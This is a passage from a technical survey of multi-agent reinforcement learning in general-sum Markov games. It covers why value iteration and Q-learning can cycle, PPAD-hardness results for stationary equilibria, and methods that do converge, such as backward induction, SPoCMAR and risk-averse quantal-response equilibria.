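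The first set consisted of the turn-taking games mentioned earlier, with 1,000 for each combination of states and actions. Among the games in which value iteration did not reach a stationary equilibrium, 48 per cent had no deterministic one. The rest had one, but value iteration did not reach it. If every player strictly prefers its action at an equilibrium, value iteration converges to it from nearby values, because the choices stop changing and the backup only evaluates a fixed policy. Values that start further away may never come close enough. If cycles of up to 100 policies are counted as successes, value iteration converged in 99.99 per cent of all the turn-taking games.

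In the second set, both players had two or three actions in every state. The utilitarian rule reached a cyclic correlated equilibrium in about 99 per cent of these games. For each size, the researchers ran eight methods on 100 games: friend values, foe values, a utilitarian Nash rule and five variants of correlated equilibrium. Stationary equilibria became harder to reach as the number of states grew, because a larger game has more groups of states that can start to cycle. In 26 per cent of the games with ten states and three actions, none of the eight methods reached a stationary equilibrium.

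The figures for cycles depend on the discount factor. The quit-or-send game has a cycle of four policies at γ = 0.75, well within the limit of 100, but a cycle of 140 at γ = 0.995, which the same test would record as a failure. Random rewards also lack the structure of designed games. In slides from 2005, Greenwald and colleagues report that the cycling in Grid Game 1 was a cyclic equilibrium, and that value iteration also reached one in a market where software agents set prices. They leave open whether value iteration always converges to a cyclic equilibrium in general-sum games, and whether every turn-taking game has a deterministic cyclic equilibrium.

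### From full sweeps to Q-learning

Theorem 1 applies directly to Q-learning, but Theorems 2 to 4 do not, because they concern sweeps that replace every value at once. Q-learning moves an entry only a fraction α of the way to its target, and α shrinks over time. This difference is harmless if the backup is a contraction. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) uses a smoothed equilibrium to make the backup a contraction, then applies standard results to show that partial steps with shrinking α reach the same fixed point as full sweeps. Without a contraction, full and partial steps may behave quite differently.

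The keep-or-send game is small enough to work out what partial steps do. Suppose the learner still updates all entries together. Let g₁ be player 1's Q-value for sending in state 1 minus its Q-value for keeping there, and let g₂ be the same difference for player 2 in state 2. At the equilibrium Q-values both are 0. Near that point, an update with learning rate α changes them by roughly α times these amounts:

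| Current choices | Change in g₁ | Change in g₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Send, keep | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| Send, send | −1.75 | +0.5 |
| Keep, send | −1.75 | −1 |
| Keep, keep | +1.25 | −1 |

The pushes drive the pair (g₁, g₂) around the origin in the same order as the full sweeps. With α = 1, each step overshoots and the rotation never shrinks. Every update also pulls the differences back towards 0, and this weaker effect decides the outcome when the steps are small. It can be measured with a distance H, which is the sum of two terms. The first is 0.5g₁ if g₁ is positive and |g₁| if it is negative. The second is 1.75g₂ if g₂ is positive and 1.25|g₂| if it is negative. The pushes in the table leave H unchanged, and the remaining terms reduce it by a fraction α, 1.75α, α and 0.25α of its size in the four rows. This assumes that four of the eight Q-values have settled at fixed distances from the other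 four, which happens quickly because their targets differ by constants. As α goes to 0 while its sum goes to infinity, the overshoot disappears and H goes to 0.

In the game where full sweeps provably never converge, small averaged steps take the Q-values to those of the stationary equilibrium. The policy still does not converge, because the players keep switching between their actions. At any moment the table gives one of the four deterministic pairs, none of which is an equilibrium. But the pushes on g₂ can cancel only if player 1 chooses to send in 2/3 of the updates, since 0.5 × 2/3 = 1 × 1/3, and those on g₁ can cancel only if player 2 chooses to send in 5/12 of them. The equilibrium probabilities can therefore be read from the record of choices made during learning, although Theorem 1 shows that they are not in the final table.

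The mathematics for such cases comes from mechanics, where static friction produces similar jumps. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) explains this mathematics for another learning rule. When the updates on both sides of a jump push back towards it, an ordinary differential equation may have no solution there. In 1960, Filippov proposed allowing the rate of change at a jump to be any weighted average of the nearby rates. This gives a differential inclusion, which specifies a set of possible directions instead of one. At the equilibrium Q-values of the keep-or-send game, the four pushes average to zero with the right weights, so the learner can come to rest there.

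The calculation covers one game, with every entry updated at the same rate. It does not show that averaging works in general, because a differential inclusion can also cycle. Proving convergence requires a quantity like H that always decreases, and none is known for general-sum games. Hakami and Dehghan (2014) claim a general result in *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games*. Their method adjusts the policy with a no-regret algorithm and updates the Q-values more slowly, so that play almost reaches a correlated equilibrium of the current stage games before the Q-values change. They use differential inclusions to argue that the process converges to the set of stationary correlated equilibria. The hard part of any such argument is analysing the slow Q-value updates. Even if the policy is always an equilibrium of the current stage games, the targets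 can jump. Differential inclusions make these jumps tractable, but they do not make the backup a contraction.

Kash and colleagues also ran their method on the keep-or-send game by updating one state at a time, following actual play with a tenth of the actions random. The policy still converged in 100 runs of each of their two successful algorithms, so the result does not depend on full sweeps. But Nash-Q's failures in the one-state game of Prasad and colleagues show that learning from samples does not ensure convergence.

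Another way to combine averaging with value iteration is to treat the stages of the cycle separately. In *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games*, Sayin (2022) divides play into rounds of 1, 2, 3 and more steps and treats each as a game of that length. The players keep separate estimates for the last step of a round, the second-to-last, and so on, and average each over the rounds. The estimates for the last step settle first, then those for the step before. Sayin proves convergence when, in each state, one player controls the transitions and the immediate payoffs are equivalent to those of a zero-sum or common-interest game. Keep-or-send appears to meet these conditions, since giving the player without a choice the same payoffs as the other would not change anyone's incentives. Ordinary Q-learning does not learn the cycle because it uses one table for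 all stages and so averages over them.

### Price cycles

Greenwald and colleagues cite pricing software as evidence that cyclic equilibria occur outside constructed examples. Two sellers who look only one move ahead tend to undercut each other until the price is so low that one of them does better by raising it, and then the undercutting starts again. In *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2002, first presented in 1999), Tesauro and Kephart let two sellers use Q-learning in three models of such markets. Learning reduced or eliminated the price wars. Both sellers' Q-values converged in every model when the discount factor was small, and in some cases when it was large. The cycles were strongest among sellers who did not plan ahead, so this is weaker support for cyclic equilibria than the citation suggests.

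A year later, Kephart and Tesauro (2000), in *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, reported a case that does resemble the cycles of value iteration. Two identical sellers could end up with identical, stationary policies that satisfied the Bellman equations exactly, or with different policies that never quite stopped changing and left a small, persistent error in the equations. The second outcome has no counterpart in single-agent Q-learning.

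A cycle in prices does not imply a cycle in policies. If both players in the keep-or-send game always send, the state alternates forever, yet their policies are stationary. Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated sellers who set prices in turn and found that Q-learning converged more often to asymmetric price cycles above the competitive level as the number of available prices grew. A seller who responds to its rival's current price can produce such a cycle with one fixed rule. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), sellers do not condition on past prices, and their actions can cycle while their Q-values do not. Prices or rewards alone therefore cannot show whether a learner is caught in the kind of cycle that value iteration falls into. That requires tracking its Q-values and policy over time.

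## How hard it is for any method to compute a stationary equilibrium

Value iteration cycles in the keep-or-send game, although a few lines of algebra solve it. Complexity theorists have good reason to doubt that any procedure can quickly find a stationary equilibrium in every Markov game. Finding even an approximate one is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, and nobody knows how to solve those hardest problems in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

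### The end of a line

PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994, is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its standard example uses a directed graph whose vertices are all the strings of N bits. Each vertex has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. The graph is too large to write down, so the input consists of two small circuits, one that computes a vertex's successor and one that computes its predecessor. The string of zeros has an arrow out and none in, and the task is to find any other vertex where a path starts or ends.

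With three bits, the line might run 000 → 101 → 011 → 110 and stop, which makes 110 a solution. If the graph also contains a separate line 001 → 100, both of its ends are also solutions. At least one solution must exist because the line from 000 has to end somewhere. The graph is finite, and the line cannot return to a vertex it has already passed, since 000 has no incoming arrow and each later vertex already has the only one it is allowed. But with 100 bits the line can have more than 10³⁰ vertices, far too many to follow.

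A problem is in PPAD if a polynomial-time procedure can convert each instance into an end-of-the-line problem and convert the solution back. It is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD can be converted into it in this way, and PPAD-complete if it is both in PPAD and PPAD-hard. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-hard problem would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes the prevailing belief that no such algorithm exists.

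Fixed points connect equilibria to lines. Classical proofs that Nash equilibria exist use Brouwer's theorem, that every continuous map from a solid ball to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point the map doesn't move. One proof of Brouwer's theorem cuts the region into small cells and follows a line from cell to cell. The line can stop only in a cell whose points the map hardly moves, which gives an approximate equilibrium.

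### From one state to many

Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with a single state and two players. With more states, computing an approximate equilibrium is still in PPAD. Deng and colleagues proved this in 2021, as did Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2022), for any number of players.

The proof has to handle the fact that a player's value is no longer linear in its own policy. In the keep-or-send game, suppose player 2 sends with probability 1/2. Player 1's value in state 1 is 4 if it always keeps and about 3.27 if it always sends. Sending half the time gives 3.5, below the midpoint of 3.64, because the policy also affects how often the game visits each state. Jin and colleagues show that when a player changes its policy in a single state, its value still moves in only one direction and at a bounded rate,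 which is enough for a fixed-point argument.

Stationary equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute even in turn-taking games, which are trivial when there is only one state because the only player with a choice takes its best action. Jin and colleagues proved this for games with many players, each controlling one state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) showed that two players are enough, even with γ = 1/2 and a permitted error that stays the same however large the game is.

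### How a game encodes a circuit

Hansen and Nie give a simpler proof for two players. They start from a PPAD-complete problem, which is to assign 0, 1 or "undetermined" to each wire of a circuit so that every gate is satisfied. Each wire becomes a state where one player chooses between 0 and 1. The wire carries 0 if the player chooses 1 with a probability below about 0.05, 1 if that probability is above about 0.93, and "undetermined" if it is in between.

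For a NOT gate, let player 2 control the input state and player 1 the output state. If player 1 chooses 0, the game moves to the input state, where player 1 gets a reward of 1 if player 2 chooses 1. If player 1 chooses 1, it gets a fixed reward on the next step, say 2/3, and nothing afterwards. With γ = 1/2, the fixed reward is worth 1/3. Choosing 0 is worth half the probability that player 2 chooses 1, plus at most 1/6 from later rewards. If the input is 1, choosing 0 is worth at least 0.46, so player 1 chooses 0. If the input is 0, choosing 0 is worth at most 0.20, so player 1 chooses 1.

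The keep-or-send game resembles a small loop of such gates. Player 2's best reply is to copy player 1, and player 1's is to do the opposite of player 2, so no pair of definite values fits. One loop is easy to solve, but it is hard to find values that fit many interlocking loops at once. A circuit would still be easy if every wire could be undetermined, but another type of gate prevents this because at least one of its two outputs must be 0 or 1.

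Hansen and Nie prove that the problem is hard for any error below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, when payoffs run from 0 to 1. This result holds even if the players strictly alternate and never have more than two actions. It does not rule out a fast method that limits every player's possible gain to, say, one per cent of the payoff range.

The gates work because players receive rewards in states that another player controls. Jin and colleagues studied turn-taking games in which each player receives rewards in only one state, which that player controls, and those rewards all have the same sign. Such games always have a deterministic stationary equilibrium, and finding an approximate equilibrium takes only polynomial time. In the keep-or-send game, by contrast, each player's reward of 3 depends on the other player's action.

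### Exact equilibria

For two-player turn-taking games, Hansen and Nie show that even the exact problem is in PPAD, and therefore PPAD-complete. In their proof, they first find equilibrium state values and then compute the policy from them. So if every number in the game's description is a fraction, some stationary equilibrium also consists of fractions, like the 2/3 and 5/12 in the keep-or-send game.

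With three players, the only stationary equilibrium of a game can have irrational probabilities. In Hansen and Nie's example, three players take turns in a ring, and each can stop the game or pass. For one choice of rewards, the only stationary equilibrium has every player pass with a probability of about 0.919, whose exact value involves √2. This probability can't be written as a fraction, so computing an exact stationary equilibrium is not in PPAD, although computing an approximate one is.

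With four players, computing an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as SQRTSUM, the problem of deciding whether the square roots of a list of whole numbers add up to at most a target t. The sum can lie so close to t that a program may need a great many digits to tell them apart. In the game that encodes this problem, the fourth player chooses between a fixed reward and a random draw from several three-player games, each with a different square root in its equilibrium. The draw is better exactly when the sum exceeds t, so the fourth player's equilibrium choice gives the answer. Q-learning works with rounded numbers and can only approximate an equilibrium, so the PPAD results matter more for it.

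### Coarse correlated equilibria

Correlated-Q does not avoid this difficulty, even though a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium of a matrix game. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that computing a stationary equilibrium of a Markov game is hard even for a weaker concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator again draws a joint action and tells each player its part, but a player must decide whether to deviate before hearing the instruction.

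Suppose the mediator in rock, paper, scissors picks an action uniformly at random and tells both players to use it. Each player's expected payoff is 0. A player who commits to any action before hearing the recommendation also expects 0, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock knows that the other player was told the same, and that paper would win.

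In a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a Markov game, each state has its own distribution over joint actions, and no player gains by replacing its whole policy before play starts. Every stationary Nash or correlated equilibrium meets this condition, so a fast method for finding either would also find a coarse one. In turn-taking games, coarse correlated and Nash equilibria are the same because only one player acts in each state, so there are no simultaneous actions to correlate. Turn-taking games are a special case of simultaneous-move games, so the hardness of finding these equilibria carries over to simultaneous-move games.

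The table compares the problems for two players when the permitted error shrinks as the game grows. In games with a fixed number of steps, policies may depend on the step.

| | Nash equilibrium | Coarse correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix game | PPAD-complete | Polynomial time |
| Fixed number of steps, turn-taking | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Fixed number of steps, simultaneous moves | PPAD-complete | Polynomial time |
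| Stationary, turn-taking | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Stationary, simultaneous moves | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

When a game has a fixed number of steps, a program can solve the last step first and work backwards. A stationary policy has no last step to start from, so the program has to find choices for all the states at once that are consistent with each other.

The turn-taking proof uses only games where correlation is useless, so it leaves open whether the problem is still hard when correlation matters. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) showed that it is in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, using games in which both players affect the rewards but only one controls the transitions. A coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game can be far from any Nash equilibrium. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still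 PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player and any fixed discount factor of at least 1/16.

These results limit a player's gain from every starting state. A weaker requirement limits only the average gain over starting states, so the policy may be badly wrong in a few of them. This amounts to letting a few gates of a circuit fail. For this version, Daskalakis and colleagues could prove hardness at a fixed error only by assuming the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, which states that satisfying all but a small fixed fraction of a circuit's gates is PPAD-hard. Without the conjecture, their permitted error had to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of states. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture in a preprint of 25 September 2026, cited in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026). If the proof is correct, neither the fixed-error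 result nor the corresponding result of Farina and colleagues would need the assumption. But *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), which mentions the announcement, still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis.

### Why a better selection rule is unlikely to help

These theorems bear on whether some selection rule could make value iteration work, though they do not concern Q-learning directly. Suppose a rule made the correlated-equilibrium backup a contraction with factor γ in every Markov game. Let γ be 1/2, let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and start from values of zero. The first sweep changes no value by more than 1, and this bound halves with each further sweep, so the twelfth sweep changes no value by more than 1/2048.

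The doubled version of Greenwald and colleagues' error bound then guarantees that no player can gain more than 1/1024 by deviating. Discounted rewards here run from 0 to 2, which makes the threshold in Hansen and Nie's theorem about 0.0012. The gain is below that, so the theorem applies. Each sweep solves one linear program per state, which takes polynomial time. If the rule is also quick to apply, twelve sweeps would solve a PPAD-hard problem, and so every problem in PPAD, in polynomial time. Such a rule is therefore very unlikely to exist.

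The same reasoning applies to any guarantee that a polynomial number of sweeps is enough, with or without a contraction, including one for Nash-Q. In simultaneous-move games, each Nash-Q backup already requires solving a PPAD-complete problem. In turn-taking games, the backup only has to pick a best action, so each sweep is fast, but computing a stationary equilibrium is still hard. Learning from samples doesn't avoid this hardness, because a program that has the game's description can generate the samples itself.

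Farina and colleagues also argue that if a well-behaved contraction could prove that stationary coarse correlated equilibria exist, all of PPAD would lie inside PLS, which complexity theorists do not expect. PLS is the class of problems whose solutions are the points where step-by-step improvement stops.

For rules that use only the Q-values, Theorem 1 of Greenwald and colleagues gives a stronger conclusion without assuming anything about running times. The original keep-or-send game and its second version have the same equilibrium Q-values but different state values. A rule that uses only the Q-values must produce the same state values in both games, so in at least one of them the equilibrium is not a fixed point of the backup. The hardness argument also casts doubt on rules that use the rewards and transitions, use information from earlier sweeps, or coordinate choices across states.

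This kind of hardness concerns worst-case running time, so it does not prove that Q-learning fails to converge. A program that tries every policy on a sufficiently fine grid always finds an approximate equilibrium, though it may take exponential time. Value iteration, by contrast, can fail even on a game whose equilibrium is easy to compute, such as keep-or-send. The games proved to be hard encode large circuits, and the games people want to solve may be much easier.

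The argument also depends on the belief that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models had disproved a related belief, the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. PPAD-hardness does not depend on this hypothesis, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential without being polynomial.

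The refutation may matter for results that rest on "ETH for PPAD", a stronger assumption that the end-of-the-line problem takes roughly exponential time. A logical formula can express that a vertex is the end of a line, so faster algorithms for 3-SAT also speed up the search for one, though perhaps not enough to refute the assumption. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) uses the assumption to show that players who learn independently cannot compute accurate coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time, even if policies may change over time.

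### Does dynamic programming have a general-sum counterpart?

Garrido-Merchán concludes that dynamic programming has no general-sum counterpart outside games with special structure. For stationary equilibria, the hardness results support this conclusion if a counterpart must be fast and work in every game. They rule out such a method under the usual belief that PPAD-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time. Theorem 1 alone would not be enough, because it covers only methods that derive the policy from the Q-values.

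The conclusion is wrong for time-dependent equilibria. Backward induction is dynamic programming, and Daskalakis and colleagues call it the folklore method for computing time-dependent coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time. Garrido-Merchán cites their online learning algorithm as the alternative to dynamic programming, but it also works backwards from the last step and estimates each step's values from those of the next.

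Garrido-Merchán's chapter on repeated games gives another counterexample, an operator that acts on whole sets of payoff vectors instead of one value per player. The operator keeps a vector if the players can achieve it by playing some action now and receiving later payoffs from the set, where a deviation can be punished with worse payoffs from the same set. The largest set that the operator leaves unchanged contains exactly the equilibrium payoffs. This is dynamic programming without a selection rule, because the operator keeps every equilibrium payoff. The resulting policies depend on the history of play, so they are not stationary.

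## Methods that do converge, and what each gives up

Hu and Wellman designed Nash-Q to reach a stationary Nash equilibrium by backing up Q-values. Other methods converge in general-sum games, but each gives up part of that aim. Some let policies depend on time or past play, and one replaces Nash equilibrium with a solution concept whose values cannot change discontinuously. The methods that still look for a stationary Nash equilibrium search for the policy and values together, and they either lack a sound guarantee or are practical only for small games.

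### Games with a last step

If a game ends after H steps, a program can solve the last step first. Nothing follows that step, so the payoffs of its stage games are the rewards. An equilibrium of each stage game gives the state values with one step left. Those values determine the stage games with two steps left, and so on back to the start. This procedure, called backward induction, yields an equilibrium in policies that depend on the state and the number of steps left.

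The arithmetic is the same as in value iteration from zero, but the program keeps a separate table for each step instead of overwriting a single one. Each table affects only the tables for earlier steps, so a jump in a selected value can't feed back into the table where it arose. In the keep-or-send game, each player's switch eventually undoes the other's, which stops a single table from settling. With separate tables, the same switches only mean that the players act differently at different steps.

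A discounted game has no last step, but distant rewards add little to the return, so Daskalakis and colleagues cut the game off after log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps. Here ε is the permitted loss as a fraction of the largest reward, with returns scaled to the same range as rewards. For a loss of 0.01, this means 47 steps if γ is 0.9 and 461 if γ is 0.99. After the cut-off, the players can follow any fixed policy, such as choosing at random.

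In the keep-or-send game, no reward exceeds 3 and γ = 3/4, so the rewards after step H are worth at most 12γᴴ in total. This bound falls below 0.01 at H = 25. If the players follow the backward-induction policy for 25 steps and then act at random, no player can gain as much as 0.01 by deviating.

The cut-off affects the players' values more than one would expect from this error. Moving it from 26 steps to 27 switches player 1's first action in state 1 from keeping to sending, and raises that player's value there from about 5.19 to 6.10. Both policies are almost exact equilibria of the same infinite game, so the cut-off determines which one is selected, even though every stage game along the way has only one equilibrium.

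### Learning a time-dependent equilibrium

Backward induction requires the rewards and transition probabilities. SPoCMAR, an algorithm by Daskalakis and colleagues, learns from sampled play instead. It is designed to find a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players must decide whether to deviate before they hear a mediator's instructions.

SPoCMAR also works from the last step to the first, and holds the value estimates for step h + 1 fixed while it learns step h. In each state, every player runs its own no-regret algorithm, using only the results of its own actions. SPoCMAR records the joint actions that occur, and its policy for that state and step is to draw one of them at random.

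Suppose Row averaged 4.50 over 1,000 recorded visits, and no single action would have averaged more than 4.52 against the actions Column took. Row can then gain at most 0.02 by ignoring the random draw and always playing one action. If the same is true of Column, the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium with an error of 0.02, and the program has reached it without solving a stage game or applying a selection rule.

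The players also have to explore. Like R-Max, SPoCMAR gives the highest possible value to states that play has rarely reached at a given step. When a new policy reaches such a state often enough, SPoCMAR stores the policy as a way of getting there and starts another round of learning. It stops when a round reaches nothing new. With S states and H steps, there are HS state-step combinations, so it runs at most HS + 1 rounds.

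Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of episodes needed grows at most in proportion to

S³A / ((1 − γ)¹⁰ε³)

where A is the largest number of actions that any one player has. With ten players and six actions each, A is 6, whereas a table over joint actions has about 60 million entries per state. But the tenth power makes the bound enormous for patient players, since raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by ten billion.

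*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) develops a finite-horizon version of Nash Q-learning for two-player zero-sum games and states an extension to general-sum games with more players. The algorithm's bound grows with only the fourth power of the horizon, but in exchange it also grows with the number of joint actions.

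SPoCMAR gives up stationarity, so the players need a clock. They also need a shared source of randomness, and a player who hears its instruction may want to disobey it. The guarantee covers only the average over starting states, so the policy may be poor in states the players rarely reach. The algorithm can't be expected to find a Nash equilibrium efficiently in every simultaneous-move game, because that problem is PPAD-hard even when the game lasts one step.

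### Nash-Q with a fixed horizon

Nash-Q can also keep a separate table for each step and update all of them during the same run. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* proves that this version converges in games where the players receive their payoffs at the end. The main condition is that small errors in a stage game's payoffs cause only small errors in the selected values.

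This condition applies only to the exact stage games that backward induction would produce, and only in states that play can reach. Estimates may cross any number of jumps before reaching those games. Hu and Wellman's theorem restricts every stage game that arises during learning. The new condition holds if each player gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium of each exact stage game.

The proof works backwards from the last step, whose entries converge because their targets do not depend on any other entries. Once these entries are accurate, the condition ensures that the values selected from them are too. The targets for the entries one step earlier then approach a limit, and the same reasoning applies to those entries.

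The argument also works when rewards arrive throughout the game. Keep-or-send meets the condition for any fixed number of steps, because the choosing player never faces a tie under the exact values. The smallest gap is 0.0625, between the values of player 1's two actions in state 1, and it recurs every five steps. Once both estimates are within 0.03 of their limits, sampling noise can no longer change the choice.

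The condition fails if an exact stage game lies on a jump, like the one halfway between Harmony and Dilemma. The targets one step earlier may then never settle. SPoCMAR avoids this by freezing its estimates for each step before learning the preceding one.

Under the theorem's conditions, the Q-values and the players' payoffs converge, and the most a player could gain by deviating shrinks to zero. The action probabilities may keep changing forever. They are guaranteed to converge only if small payoff errors cause only small errors in the selected strategies.

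The method still needs a lot of computation because it solves a stage game after every transition. In the paper's experiments, Nash-Q finished only a repeated stag hunt, where the players met their objective in every evaluation episode. It ran out of time after 96 hours on each of the other seven tasks. Learners that solve no stage games finished those seven. For the best performer on each task, a search for profitable deviations found total gains below 0.05 on six tasks and 0.206 on the seventh. These learners have no general convergence guarantee, and a limited search can miss a profitable deviation.

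### Players who hedge and make mistakes

Yizhou Zhang and Eric Mazumdar keep the infinite horizon and stationary policies but change what counts as an equilibrium. In *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, two players guard against each other's behaviour and choose imperfectly. In a single stage game with payoff matrix Rᵢ, player i tries to maximise

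Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = min [ πᵢRᵢp + Dᵢ(p, π₋ᵢ) ] − εᵢνᵢ(πᵢ), with the minimum running over distributions p on the other player's actions

The first term, πᵢRᵢp, is player i's expected payoff if the other player uses p. Player i prepares for the worst p, but the penalty Dᵢ grows as p moves away from the other player's actual strategy π₋ᵢ. A weak penalty makes player i very cautious, and a strong one makes it trust π₋ᵢ. The function νᵢ is lowest when player i mixes its actions evenly, so the last term discourages it from always choosing the best action, and a larger εᵢ leads to more mistakes.

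A pair of strategies is a risk-averse quantal-response equilibrium if neither player can raise its own objective Uᵢ by changing strategy alone. In a Markov game, each player applies its own objective to its Q-values in every state and can hedge against the transition probabilities in a similar way.

To show that the equilibrium is unique, Zhang and Mazumdar give each player an imaginary adversary who chooses p. Player i and its adversary have exactly opposed interests. The other player's actual strategy affects player i only through Dᵢ, which contains no payoffs.

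Let z be a list of the strategies of all four participants, and let F(z) list the gradients of their costs. The game is strictly monotone if

(z − z′) · (F(z) − F(z′)) > 0

for any two different lists z and z′. The payoff matrices cancel from this expression because each player and its adversary value the same payoff with opposite signs. The condition therefore depends only on the penalties, not on the game.

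Strict monotonicity rules out a second equilibrium, just as a strictly increasing function cannot cross zero twice. If z is an equilibrium, no participant can lower its cost by moving towards z′, so (z − z′) · F(z) ≤ 0. If z′ is also an equilibrium, then (z′ − z) · F(z′) ≤ 0. The sum of these inequalities contradicts strict monotonicity unless z = z′.

Chicken illustrates the effect. Suppose that shifting probability t between the opponent's two actions carries a penalty of ct², and that the mistake term is m/2 times the sum of the squared action probabilities. The game is strictly monotone whenever m exceeds c/4. With c = 14 and m = 4, a single equilibrium replaces the three Nash equilibria, and each driver yields with probability about 0.60. Each driver's expected payoff is 4.30, and either could gain about 0.09 by always yielding.

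### How patient the hedging players can be

Convergence of the Q-values requires more than uniqueness, because the equilibrium must also move slowly when the payoffs change. Zhang and Mazumdar replace strict monotonicity with the stronger requirement that its left-hand side be at least α times the squared distance between z and z′. Suppose no payoff changes by more than d, and the players have A₁ and A₂ actions. Adding the two equilibrium inequalities then shows that the strategies move by a distance of at most

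2(√A₁ + √A₂)d / α

With two actions each and α = 1, a payoff change of 0.01 can move the strategies by at most 0.057.

This removes the jump between Harmony and Dilemma. When c = 0.3 and m = 0.1, raising the weight on Harmony from 0.49 to 0.51 also raises each player's probability of choosing its Harmony action from 0.49 to 0.51, and its expected payoff rises from 0.948 to 0.952. The Nash value jumps from 0.851 to 1.051 over the same interval.

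A value can be continuous and still change too quickly for the backup to be a contraction. In this example the payoffs change by 0.002 and the value by 0.004, so the backup is a contraction only if γ is below 1/2. For γ = 0.9, m would have to exceed 0.18, and each player would then choose the worse action in Harmony more than 22 per cent of the time, even though the other action is better whatever the opponent does.

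The convergence theorem gives a sufficient condition for all games:

γ ≤ α / (α + 2L(√A₁ + √A₂))

Here L limits how fast the penalty Dᵢ can change with the other player's strategy. The inequality has to be strict, because at equality the proof gives a contraction factor of 1. When it is strict, Q-learning with the usual learning rates converges to the equilibrium.

But the condition allows only small discount factors. To satisfy the requirement on α, Dᵢ must be at least α/2 times the squared distance between p and π₋ᵢ. Two deterministic strategies are √2 apart, so the penalty between them is at least α. It is also at most √2L, which means that L is at least α/√2. Substituting this into the condition gives

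γ < 1 / (1 + √2(√A₁ + √A₂))

If each player has two actions, γ must be below 1/5, so a reward two steps ahead counts for less than 4 per cent of an immediate one. With six actions each, the limit is about 1/8. These limits hold for any choice of penalties, so the abstract's claim of convergence in "all infinite-horizon general-sum Markov games" is true only for very impatient players. A finer proof that treated the two kinds of penalty separately could allow γ to approach 1, but only if players chose almost at random.

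The theorem also requires Dᵢ to satisfy the triangle inequality, which no smooth penalty with the necessary curvature does. This flaw is easy to repair because the proof needs only the limit L. The paper covers two-player games and reports no experiments.

It also gives no bound on how far the result may be from a Nash equilibrium. For a single stage game in which each player has two actions, the penalties used for Chicken give a simple bound. Let r be the most that one player can change the other's payoff by switching actions. Hedging can lower a player's payoff by at most r²/(4c), and the mistake term can vary by at most m/4, so no player can gain more than r²/(4c) + m/4 by deviating.

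A larger c reduces the loss from hedging, but m must exceed c/4, so the possible loss from mistakes rises. The best compromise is c = 2r, with m just above r/2, which makes the bound slightly more than r/4. In Chicken, r is 7 and the bound is about 1.75, well above the actual gain of 0.09. In a Markov game, these errors can add up over many steps.

### Searching for values and policies together

Theorem 1 of *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* does not apply to a learner that stores a policy as well as its Q-values. Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2015), in *Two-Timescale Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, build such a learner from an optimisation problem. It chooses state values vᵢ and policies πᵢ to minimise

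f = Σ [ vᵢ(s) − Σ πᵢ(s, aᵢ) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ], with the outer sum over players and states and the inner sum over player i's actions

subject to Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ≤ vᵢ(s) for every action. Here Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) is an average over the other players' current policies. Under the constraints f is never negative, and it equals 0 exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games a related problem has no misleading local minima, but in general-sum games ordinary descent can get stuck above 0.

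The OFF-SGSP algorithm uses a known model, and ON-SGSP learns from samples. In ON-SGSP, every agent observes all actions and rewards. The values adjust quickly to the current policy, which changes slowly. The size of a policy step depends on the action's probability and its advantage, which is the action's Q-value minus the state's value. A policy can therefore stop changing only when every action a player uses has zero advantage.

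That leaves some rest points that are not equilibria, because an unused action might still be profitable. According to the convergence proof, these points are unstable. The proof assumes that play keeps returning to every state under every policy, which is false in the keep-or-send game when both players keep. The suggested workaround is to restart the game occasionally in a random state. The proof also assumes that the differential equation behind the policy updates has stable rest points for the policy to approach.

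The stability argument has a gap. ON-SGSP raises an action's probability when its advantage, summed over all players, is positive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, defecting against a cooperator raises the defector's payoff from 3 to 5 but lowers the cooperator's from 3 to 0, so the sum is negative and the rule makes defection less likely.

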